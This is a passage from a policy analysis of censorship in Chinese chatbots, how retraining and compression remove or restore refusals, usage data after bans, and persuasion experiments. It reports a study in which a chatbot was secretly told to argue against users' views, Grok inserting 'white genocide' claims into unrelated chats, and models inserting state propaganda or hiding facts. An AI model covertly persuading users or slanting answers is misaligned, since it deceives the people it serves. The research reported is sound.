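| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

The topic affected the results, but a country's relations with China did not. For questions about how a country treats its opposition, the average rose from 23% in English to 65% in Mandarin. Qwen's figures were otherwise low, but it inserted Chinese positions in 86% of its English answers about countries' policies towards Taiwan, the highest rate of the four models. Of all the English answers to questions about Taiwan itself, 81% failed. Qwen prefaced a description of Taiwanese food with a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

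CEIAS attributes the spillover to Chinese technical standards. To get approval, a provider must submit a test of 2,000 questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them. A model trained to recognise sensitive topics and give safe answers could easily do the same with questions about Estonia or Kenya. But the large differences between four models subject to the same standards suggest that each company's choices matter too.

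The test also can't show whether an answer reflects the model's weights or the hosting service, because OpenRouter's hosts may add system prompts or run altered versions of the models. Each model answered each question only once in each language, and the test included no Western model. One would be a useful comparison on Taiwan policy, where an accurate account of a government's position may itself contain "One China" language.

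Political subjects may also affect the code a model writes. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike in which R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Severe flaws became up to 50% more likely when the request included a politically sensitive detail, such as a statement that the program would be used in Tibet.

### What survives retraining

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a modified version of DeepSeek's R1, in early 2025 and named it after the year of American independence. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, says the aim was to remove Communist Party censorship from R1 without weakening its reasoning. The company tested it on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* (2025) reports that the original R1 censored about 85% of its replies and R1 1776 censored none.

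*R1dacted* likewise found no censored replies to its 10,030 questions, but it also checked accuracy on 600 of them. Two OpenAI models compared R1 1776's answers with answers the researchers had obtained from the original R1 by getting round its restrictions. One judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin, for instance, as a student leader in the 1989 protests, and a confident error like this may leave a reader no better informed than a refusal would. AI judges can also be wrong about obscure dissidents, so the size of the accuracy gap is uncertain.

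In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that the smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 would still refuse. The uncompressed version refused none of the topics sensitive in China. A compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own API had been running the compressed version and that the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Until then, some customers of a model advertised as uncensored could get the refusals that Perplexity had tried to remove.

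Retraining had apparently suppressed the restrictions without erasing them. Compression doesn't always bring them back. Lin describes another group that used it to remove restrictions from R1 and reported little loss of ability.

Retraining can also add restrictions to an American model. DeepSeek retrained Meta's Llama 3.3, and Perplexity then retrained DeepSeek's version to make the smaller R1 1776. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's version refused questions on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights that Meta's original answered. *R1dacted* found censorship in only 0.15% of the same DeepSeek model's replies. The two studies used different questions and definitions, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek's retraining restricted the model.

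A model that rarely censors its replies in English can still use slanted framing in Chinese. *R1dacted* found that one of the six smaller DeepSeek models, with seven billion parameters, censored 0.29% of its replies, but the same model used official framing in most of its answers in Frank's Chinese-language test.

A company could accidentally introduce restrictions into its own model by training it on a Chinese model's replies. In *R1dacted*, a small Qwen model was retrained on 1,000 ordinary training examples and 30 censored replies about Taiwan. The retrained model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began censoring other political subjects too. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the change.

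### Russian products built on Qwen

Several Russian products that count as domestic were developed from Alibaba's Qwen models. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B. T-Bank's T-Pro and T-Lite, and MTS AI's Cotype, use successive generations of Qwen. Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch, on an architecture that its engineers describe as modelled on DeepSeek's.

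A model's architecture is the arrangement of its calculations and contains nothing learned from text, so GigaChat can copy DeepSeek's architecture without inheriting DeepSeek's political answers. A product that starts from Qwen's weights keeps whatever Qwen learned that later training does not overwrite.

A Russian company that builds on Qwen may inherit more or less of its handling of topics sensitive in China, depending on whether the company starts from the base model or the finished chat model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the numbers inside the two versions of Qwen2.5 as they process a prompt. The researchers trained the base model to match the chat model's numbers on harmless prompts. The two then also matched on other subjects, but differed sharply on topics sensitive in China. The same procedure with Meta's Llama 2 produced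 no such gap, which suggests that Alibaba's post-training changed how Qwen handles these topics.

A Russian company that begins with the base model could avoid some of Alibaba's restrictions, though not any slant that Qwen picked up from Chinese state media in pre-training. The company then adds its own training and filters. In the audits of Russian chatbots, most refusals and false answers were on Russian subjects, which fits restrictions added in Russia. The audits don't show whether a product built on Qwen also avoids discussing Tiananmen. Researchers could test this by asking YandexGPT, GigaChat and the original Qwen the same questions about China in Russian.

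Under Russia's AI law, a model built on Qwen could qualify as "national" but not as "sovereign". The planned test would check the model against Russian values, so Chinese restrictions inherited from Qwen would count against it only if they conflicted with those values.

### Regulating by the developer's name

A regulator that bans DeepSeek by name has to decide whether the ban covers the copy Microsoft hosts, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained, and Perplexity's R1 1776. Read literally, the American order for civilian agencies would exclude R1 1776 as a product developed using DeepSeek, even though Perplexity made it to answer questions that R1 refused. A rule aimed at data transfers can reasonably depend on who runs the servers, but one aimed at political answers would need tests of the finished product, in the languages its customers use and in the exact version they receive. Under the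 disclosure rule that American officials have discussed, customers would learn which model a product contains but not how it answers.

A model's name can mislead people about how it behaves even when nobody has reported that it contains Chinese weights. In Frank's screen, Amazon's Nova censored Chinese subjects 38 percentage points more than Western ones, and Frank suggests that its training data may be the cause.

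A developer's nationality is no better a guide to a model's broader moral values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires on moral and social values, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. These results don't support banning Chinese models to keep out Chinese moral values.

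## Which models people use after a ban

A ban can change the answers a population gets only if many people were using the banned model and then switch to one that answers differently. DeepSeek, which several governments have restricted, had an estimated 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but little in North America and Europe, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, an Associated Press story on ClickOrlando, adds Microsoft estimates of about 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, and 11–14% in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda.

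A large market share can still mean few users. Microsoft had earlier estimated that about 8% of working-age Belarusians used AI tools. If 56% of them used DeepSeek, that would be only about 4% of the working-age population.

### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows computers whose users let them send diagnostic information, or telemetry, to the company. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how they turn this into an estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI:

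*AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor*

The researchers count visits to 19 AI sites and leave out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use a month. They base the mobile factor on the ratio of phone traffic to computer traffic in each country, with a correction for people who use AI on both. Where unusually few people share their data, the researchers blend the country's result with the world average. For example, if a country's sharing rate is half the average, its own figure and the world average each make up half of the estimate.

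The method is better suited to estimating how many people use AI than which chatbot they use, because scaling up from computers to phones adds users without showing which apps they open. Misra and colleagues also warn that their data are limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Neither document explains how Microsoft calculated DeepSeek's market share.

The 89% estimate of DeepSeek's share in China is almost certainly too high. The 19 sites include DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, but not Doubao, Kimi or Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao. If Microsoft used the same list to calculate market shares, it left out DeepSeek's largest competitor.

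Figures from QuestMobile, a Chinese company that measures app use, support this explanation. Chow reports in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* that Doubao had 157 million monthly users in August 2025, while DeepSeek was losing market share. KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025) reports that Doubao had 155 million weekly users in December, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek. Microsoft put the total number of AI users in China at just over 195 million in mid-2025. If 89% of them had used only DeepSeek, only about 21 million people could have used any other chatbot.

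Doubao has since moved further ahead. TechNode (2026) reports QuestMobile's figures for the first half of 2026, when Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Qwen had 167 million and DeepSeek had 130 million. China's AI apps had 499 million users in total in May, so DeepSeek reached about a quarter of them. The three leading apps' figures add up to more than that total, so many people must use more than one. These figures exclude AI features built into phones and other apps. Fortune (2026) also calls Doubao China's most-used AI app and reports that it had 100 million daily users over the New Year holiday in February.

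Microsoft's estimates for Russia and Belarus don't have the same gap, because its list includes the main Russian chatbots, Alice and GigaChat. But the estimates still rest on limited data and may be out of date. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of people using AI grew by 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. It gives no new figures for DeepSeek, and the new users may have chosen other chatbots.

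Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells Copilot, a competing chatbot on its own list, and has banned its employees from using DeepSeek, according to ClickOrlando. But it also rents out DeepSeek's models through its cloud service, so DeepSeek's popularity can help its business as well as hurt it. The missing Chinese apps are a stronger reason to doubt the 89% figure than Microsoft's possible motives.

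### Why DeepSeek's share varies so much

DeepSeek did best where American chatbots are hard to get, often because the American companies themselves restrict access. Foreign models remain legal in Russia, for example, but OpenAI does not serve users there. High use of DeepSeek in Russia is therefore better evidence of the possible effects of geo-blocks than of developer bans.

Restrictions explain only part of DeepSeek's popularity. OpenAI also refuses to serve Iran, but DeepSeek's share was much lower there than in Russia. Microsoft says price is another cause, because DeepSeek's chatbot is free and requires no credit card. Chinese companies have also promoted it in Africa through partnerships and telecom services, and Microsoft estimates that use there is two to four times as high as in other regions. According to ClickOrlando, DeepSeek was popular in many places where it was the default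 chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. People who use their phone's default chatbot may never have compared it with another.

These causes tend to occur together. A country under American sanctions may have few people with international credit cards, many Chinese phones and no official access to ChatGPT. Comparing market shares therefore cannot show how much each cause contributes.

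Bans cannot explain why so few people in North America and Europe use DeepSeek, since most Western restrictions apply only to officials. South Korea went further by suspending new downloads for ten weeks in early 2025. Microsoft found minimal use there in the second half of the year, months after downloads had resumed. Microsoft attributes the low use to established alternatives that already met local needs.

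The suspension may have helped those alternatives, but ChatGPT also gained users for other reasons. In April 2025, while the suspension was still in force, a trend for turning photographs into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli's animated films brought millions of Koreans to ChatGPT. The trend would probably have spread anyway, because it depended on a ChatGPT feature. Microsoft also credits government policy and better Korean in OpenAI's models for the growth in AI use that year. Download figures from before, during and after the ten weeks would help show the suspension's effect, but only partly, since existing users kept the app and anyone could open the website.

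### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT helps show what people do when they lose a chatbot, which market shares from a single period cannot do. The country's data protection authority announced the block on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare them with Italy.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studies how Italy's ban affected programmers' work. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, on more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four days after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that influenced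 all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

The ban had no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became more productive. On an average day, about 23% of them did some work the study could count, and the ban raised this share by roughly two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. More experienced programmers closed slightly fewer issues (entries that record bugs and other tasks). One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's code in early 2023 contained errors that beginners struggled to spot, so losing access to it saved them time.

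In an earlier version of this research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about half for two days. That figure covered only software releases, which are rare, by users who belonged to an organisation. Those users' total activity did not change significantly. The 2024 paper replaces the earlier version and uses a much larger sample, so the claim that the ban halved output no longer stands.

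Both versions found signs that Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day after it began, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than predicted from searches in other European Union countries. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and measures interest relative to other searches, not the share of Italians who looked for a VPN. The increase faded over the next three days.

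People who search for a VPN may not go on to use one, so the economists also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is. Use of its ordinary entry points barely changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for a firewall to recognise and block, was about 9% higher over the week. This is direct evidence that some people changed their behaviour, but few internet users rely on Tor, and the data don't show that those who changed were trying to reach ChatGPT.

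*Beyond Code* (2025), another study that uses the Italian ban, explains how such workarounds distort the results. A comparison between countries averages over everyone in Italy, including people who never lost access. If *c* is the share of users who got round the block and the block had no effect on them, then

*measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people who lost access*

If 30% of people got round the ban, the study's estimate would be only 70% of the ban's effect on everyone else. This complicates research on productivity, but the share who get round the ban, *c*, is also one of the most important quantities for working out which models people encounter. Searches and Tor use give only a rough indication of it.

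The Italian studies also do not show where the other users went. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout the ban, so programmers who lost ChatGPT could keep using a model from the same developer. Four weeks was also a short time to form new habits, and there were far fewer good chatbots in 2023 than there are now.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

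Longer restrictions don't necessarily reduce use either. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the abstracts of preprints, scientific papers put online before publication. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of older abstracts, then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals.

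By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI did not offer it and the government blocked it. The figure for countries with legal access was about 11%. Chinese alternatives cannot explain the difference, because it appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of that month.

Chinese scientists may have used ChatGPT more because they needed more help with English, in which case they might have used it even more without the restrictions. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher in the countries without legal access, though there was no significant difference during ChatGPT's first ten weeks, when it had no major competitor.

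This comparison only partly solves the problem. Scientists in Japan and China may face different pressure to publish in English, and over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the result is largely about one country. The program also detected only one use of ChatGPT, polishing abstracts. If scientists elsewhere used it more for programming, the study would miss that. There is good evidence that the restrictions did not stop scientists from using ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence on whether scientists would have used it more without them.

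Scientists are also unusual users because they have a professional reason to want a particular tool. A market in accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers quickly developed to supply people like them. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a letter has much less reason to pay for a workaround when Doubao is free. Research on digital piracy, which Bao and colleagues cite, suggests that restrictions can deter casual users even when they fail to stop committed ones.

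### Small costs and low demand

Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the 2013 study of deleted Chinese posts, makes this difference central to *Censored*, her 2018 book on the Great Firewall. Roberts argues that censorship can work by adding friction, meaning that information takes a little more time, money or effort to reach, even if people can still find it. A foreign page may load slowly or require a VPN. Most people have little at stake in any one political fact, so they turn to whatever is easier to reach. The few who care enough can get round the block, which also makes the system less irritating to the people most likely to complain.

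A sudden ban can lead people to look for ways around it. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that when China abruptly blocked Instagram, users there took up tools to get around censorship. These people already used Instagram and noticed its loss. Italian users of ChatGPT were in a similar position in 2023.

These findings suggest that the effect of a ban depends on how attached people are to the model and how good the alternatives are. A sudden block on a popular chatbot would lead many users to look for a VPN. Few people would try to get around a block on a chatbot that few had tried, but that block would also change little. A block would be most effective in a country with good domestic substitutes, where it is so old that a generation of users has never tried the service, and China comes closest to this.

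People don't get around a block partly because it is difficult, but they may also have little interest in the blocked material. Chen and Yang (2019) separated these two explanations in an experiment with students in Beijing, published as *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They gave randomly chosen students free access to the uncensored internet, which removed most of the difficulty and expense of getting round the Great Firewall. If these had been the only obstacles, the students with access should have started reading much more of what the censors block.

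According to Kreitmeir and Raschky's summary, access alone did not increase the students' demand for uncensored information. When the researchers combined access with encouragement to use it, students read more uncensored news, and their knowledge and political beliefs changed. Because the researchers assigned access and encouragement at random, differences between the students cannot explain the result.

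The experiment suggests that lifting China's block on ChatGPT might change people's exposure to political information less than one would expect, since many would keep using Doubao and wouldn't seek out sensitive subjects. But it also suggests that people who do receive different political information can change their minds, so what a chatbot says matters when someone asks about those subjects.

People can also encounter foreign political views through a chatbot without looking for them. The students had to decide to open a news site, but a student who switched from Doubao to ChatGPT for help with mathematics would also get ChatGPT's answer when a political question came up in an essay. Low demand for uncensored news therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of changing someone's main chatbot.

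### From market share to refusals

Researchers can estimate a country's exposure to refusals by multiplying each model's share of the country's questions, taken from usage data, by its refusal rate, taken from audits, and adding up the results.

Microsoft's estimate suggests that DeepSeek receives 56% of chatbot questions in Belarus, and Pan and Xu measured a 36% refusal rate for DeepSeek on questions about Chinese politics. If both figures hold, DeepSeek adds about 20 percentage points (0.56 × 0.36) to the country's refusal rate on that subject. With a 5% share, it would add 1.8 points.

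A ban removes this contribution but adds refusals from whatever people use instead. If *s* is the replacement's refusal rate and *c* is the share of DeepSeek's questions that still reach it through workarounds, then

*change in E = (1 − c) × u × (s − r)*

The table uses refusal rates from the same audit and assumes that nobody gets round the ban.

| Replacement for DeepSeek | Its refusal rate | Change if DeepSeek had 56% | Change if DeepSeek had 5% |
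|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | −20.2 points | −1.8 points |
| ChatGLM | 10% | −14.6 points | −1.3 points |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | −2.2 points | −0.2 points |
| BaiChuan | 60% | +13.4 points | +1.2 points |

If DeepSeek still received 30% of its questions after a ban, the largest reduction would shrink from 20.2 points to 14.1. If DeepSeek's share were 5%, no replacement would change the total by more than two points. Most Western countries that have restricted DeepSeek are closer to that 5% share, and their bans mainly cover officials, so the effect on the public would be even smaller. A ban could have a much larger effect in Belarus or Russia, but people there would have more trouble getting an American replacement.

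The calculation is only an illustration. The 36% rate is for questions in Chinese, whereas someone in Minsk would be more likely to ask in Russian. Pan and Xu found lower refusal rates in English but didn't test Russian. They also used a 2025 version of DeepSeek, and the company has released new models since.

The topic matters even more. In Liu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek refused 90.3% of requests for help with lawful political activity set in China and 11.1% of those set in a foreign democracy. At a 56% market share, DeepSeek would add 51 percentage points to the overall refusal rate for the first kind of request and 6 for the second. People in Belarus probably ask about Chinese politics very rarely. If one question in a thousand were on that subject, DeepSeek's 20 points would mean two more refusals in every 10,000 questions.

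A Belarusian who had to replace DeepSeek with Yandex's Alice could get more propaganda about the war in Ukraine, which may matter more than any difference in refusals. In Policy Genome's small Russian-language test, Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda about the war far more often than DeepSeek used Kremlin terms.

An audit may also miss some of what users experience. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, which can bypass the filters in a company's app. When they tried the services by hand, they found that a sensitive question could end the conversation. Ernie Bot, for instance, sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the earlier exchange. This counts as only one lost answer in a refusal rate, although the user also loses the earlier answers.

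Errors in the usage data also affect the result. In Ablove and colleagues' test of Chinese services, Doubao blocked 6% of the 80 questions in simplified Chinese at least once in five tries, Qwen 30% and DeepSeek 38%. Weighting these rates by QuestMobile's user numbers for the three apps gives an exposure of about 18%. With Microsoft's 89% share for DeepSeek, that app alone would contribute 33 points, nearly double the first estimate. Neither figure is a true refusal rate, because a question counts as blocked even if four of five tries succeeded, and numbers of users only approximate numbers of questions.

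The same choice makes little difference for requests to help with political activity in China. In Liu and colleagues' English-language test, the three apps' average refusal rate, weighted by QuestMobile's numbers, is about 90%, the same as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's users could get more answers to questions about politics by moving to Doubao, but probably no more help with a petition.

The exposure formula counts a refusal the same way whoever asked the question, so even an accurate average would hide differences between users. Pan and Xu point out that politically informed users may ask sensitive questions mainly to test a chatbot, and learn little whether or not it answers. A refusal matters more to someone who knows nothing about the subject and wants basic facts from the chatbot.

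## The arguments for and against choosing a population's models

A government that knew exactly how a ban would change its population's chatbot answers would still have to justify making that choice for people. The usual justification is that the government is protecting them. This argument has four premises:

1. A foreign model carries values hostile to the society that uses it.
2. Exposure to those values changes what people believe.
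3. A ban reduces the exposure.
4. The models people use instead are better.

Russian, Chinese and American officials have all made at least part of this argument. In 2023 Putin told a conference that some Western search engines and generative models work in a "selective, biased way" and sometimes "ignore and cancel" Russian culture (The Moscow Times' *Putin says Russia must rival dangerous Western AI*, 2023). Two years later he stated the second premise explicitly, saying that generative models can influence "people's worldviews" and that Russia therefore needs "value-based sovereignty" and cannot depend critically on foreign systems (TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*).

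In China, the standards committee TC260 lists harm to "ideological security" among the risks of AI-generated content. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) also has a category of "cognitive risks", which includes the use of social media bots to shape public values. The second version, from September 2025, covers more kinds of risk, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" unwavering. Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity in Beijing, criticized foreign models more directly, saying that some had produced separatist content about Tibet (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*).

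The American government's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommends that CAISI study whether Chinese models censor answers or follow Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publish evaluations where appropriate. It also recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

### Hostile to a society or to its government

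Some evidence supports the first premise. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek hides key information and inserts Chinese propaganda in answers about Estonia's security. CEIAS took the idea for its own test from that report and found similar insertions in answers about many countries. Estonia is a small country next to Russia, so its voters have good reason to want accurate answers about its defence.

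But a model can work against a government's interests without working against those of the people it governs. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the Kremlin's promotion of "traditional values" to protests over fraud in parliamentary elections. The young, urban protesters spoke of human rights and civic accountability, and Putin concluded that Western values had become a means of destabilising the regime. By that standard, a chatbot that explained how to monitor a polling station could count as a foreign threat, even though many Russians had protested for honest elections.

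A defender of bans could avoid this problem by objecting only to falsehoods and hidden omissions. Estonia can show which facts DeepSeek left out, and anyone can check them, but there is no way to check whether an answer respects "the priority of the spiritual over the material". This narrower standard applies equally to domestic products, so Alice's false answers about Bucha would fail it.

Choosing a population's models by their country of origin would also be hard. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues found that models from one country can differ widely in how they rate public figures, so a government would need evidence about each model it wanted to ban.

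### What the persuasion experiments found

Chatbots can change people's minds by arguing openly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

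The AI apparently won by supplying more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could rarely tell that their partner was making things up. This supports the second premise, because people may not discount a chatbot's false claims.

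Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation therefore does little lasting harm, but a chatbot that people use every day could keep repeating its arguments.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For the first group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot,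 but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The confidence interval for the covert campaign's effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the campaign may have had no effect on this question. There was an effect on a more precise three-question scale, but it was only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

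The chatbot rarely had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to the platform. But this rarity was only part of the reason opinions didn't change more. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations offered the fewest, yet their opinions changed no more.

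These results make foreign chatbots with few users look less dangerous. If 5% of a country's voters used a chatbot with the same covert effect, support for the policy would change by about 0.05 percentage points, or five voters in 10,000. Velez and colleagues caution that even small effects could matter in a close election.

A side experiment on the same platform is more relevant to slanted answers. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot told to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation about basic income. About three-fifths of the effect remained three weeks later. People who ask Kimi about China's government in Chinese similarly raise the subject themselves and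 get one side of it.

Few American conversations with Claude are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when 5.75% of these conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% on elections or voting.

Banning a developer because its models are persuasive could also backfire if people switch to a more persuasive model. The covert experiment's platform ran on both DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test of single conversations about basic income, Claude moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56, although chance could explain the gap. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven American models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A persuasive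 model isn't necessarily biased, but if its developer slanted it, the effect on opinions could be larger.

Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested the most worrying case, in which a chatbot leaves out facts for years and no other source supplies them. Their chatbots made arguments that users could notice, and the participants lived in countries with a free press. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A pupil who learns history from one approved chatbot may not react this way, because when an event is left out, the pupil sees no claim to object to.

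The best indirect evidence on how prolonged omission of information affects beliefs comes from Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing. Students' political beliefs changed once they had both access to uncensored news and encouragement to read it, so their earlier beliefs had evidently depended in part on what they had not read. The experiment used news sites, and nobody has run a comparable one with chatbots.

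### Dependence and the replacement

The third premise is weak in most countries that have restricted DeepSeek, because few people there used it and the restrictions mainly cover officials. Defenders can reply that a ban is meant to prevent future dependence. A country that waited until most of its people relied on a foreign chatbot would find a ban much more disruptive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could tilt public debates by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to those models.

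This is a good reason to have an alternative ready, but a government can support one without banning the foreign product. The danger can also come from a domestic company, as it did for American users of Grok, which is made by an American company. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments.

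The fourth premise therefore needs evidence about the actual replacement model, which could produce more propaganda, as Alice might in Russia, or refuse more requests, as some American models might in Australia.

One reply is that a domestic developer is easier to hold to account, since local courts can order it to change and local journalists can investigate it. This is an advantage in a country with independent courts and newspapers, but people there can also expose a foreign chatbot's slant and warn others about it, so a ban is less necessary. If the government controls the courts and the press, a domestic developer answers mainly to the government.

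### A society's right to its own models

The case for self-determination is that a society may want models that reflect its own language, history and norms, as it may want its own schools and broadcasters, even if foreign models aren't dangerous. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". Putin complained in his 2023 speech that many systems use Western data and serve the Western market. Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023) summarises his alternative as models based on traditional values and the languages of all of Russia's peoples.

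The complaint about data has some basis. Zhang Xi told Zou that Chinese text makes up only 1.3% of the data in global training sets. Speakers of smaller languages have even more reason to worry that a model knows little about their laws and customs.

However, a government's values may differ from its people's. Chinese models' answers match the party's positions on many political subjects, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that their answers to broader moral questions were closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's.

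A government that wanted to represent its people could compare a model's answers with a representative survey. Russia's draft test instead compares them with reference data at a state institute. Even with a survey, a national model built around the majority's answers could leave out minority views. Content about Tibet that Zhang calls separatist, for example, may express what some Tibetans think.

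Defenders of bans can answer that governments already choose school curricula for divided societies, and that elected governments have some authority to do so. The comparison is fair for chatbots in schools, but adults can read what they like outside school, and a network block restricts them at home too. If people want a model that reflects their norms, a government can subsidize one, and they will have a reason to use it without a ban.

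The Chinese initiative would also restrain China's own companies. It calls on suppliers to "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they serve, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it, which is hard to reconcile with the first principle. If the Estonian findings are right and the slant is deliberate, its answers about Estonia conflict with the second.

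### The right to receive information

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human-rights treaty, protects people's freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds regardless of frontiers". That wording comes from General Comment 34 by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty. Russia and the United States are parties to the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

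A state may restrict expression to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals, but each restriction must pass strict tests of necessity and proportionality (Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, *General comment No. 34 on Article 19 ICCPR*). The Human Rights Committee says restrictions on websites and similar systems "generally should be content-specific" and rejects generic bans on particular sites and systems (quoted in *Principles for a Fundamental Rights-Complaint use of Digital Technologies in Electoral Processes*). It also objects to banning a site only because it criticises the government (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Human Rights Committee*).

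The committee wrote this before chatbots were common, but its wording covers any electronic system for spreading information. China's block on foreign chatbots is the kind of generic ban the committee rejects. Indonesia had a permitted reason to act against Grok, since the sexual images violated other people's rights, but its block also stopped every harmless use of the chatbot. X's later restriction on image editing was much more specific. Australia's rule for officials' devices hardly affects the public's right.

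A defender of bans might say that a censored chatbot does little for the right to receive information. The UN's expert on free expression and three regional counterparts share part of that concern. They declared in October 2025 that the right "must be embedded throughout the lifecycle of AI", including training (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Joint UN, OSCE, OAS, ACHPR Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression* (2025)). But the right extends to "ideas of all kinds", so people may also choose to hear a foreign government's side. Even if a chatbot is slanted, a ban fails the necessity test if a milder measure would protect people equally well.

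### Measures short of a ban

| Measure | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of government demands | Secret pressure on developers | Restrictions that no government asked for |
| Notices when law shapes an answer | Omissions that the developer knows about | Slant learned from training text |
| Published audits | Buyers' ignorance of how models differ | The slanted answers themselves |
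| Ban on officials' devices | Risks to government data and official work | The public's exposure |
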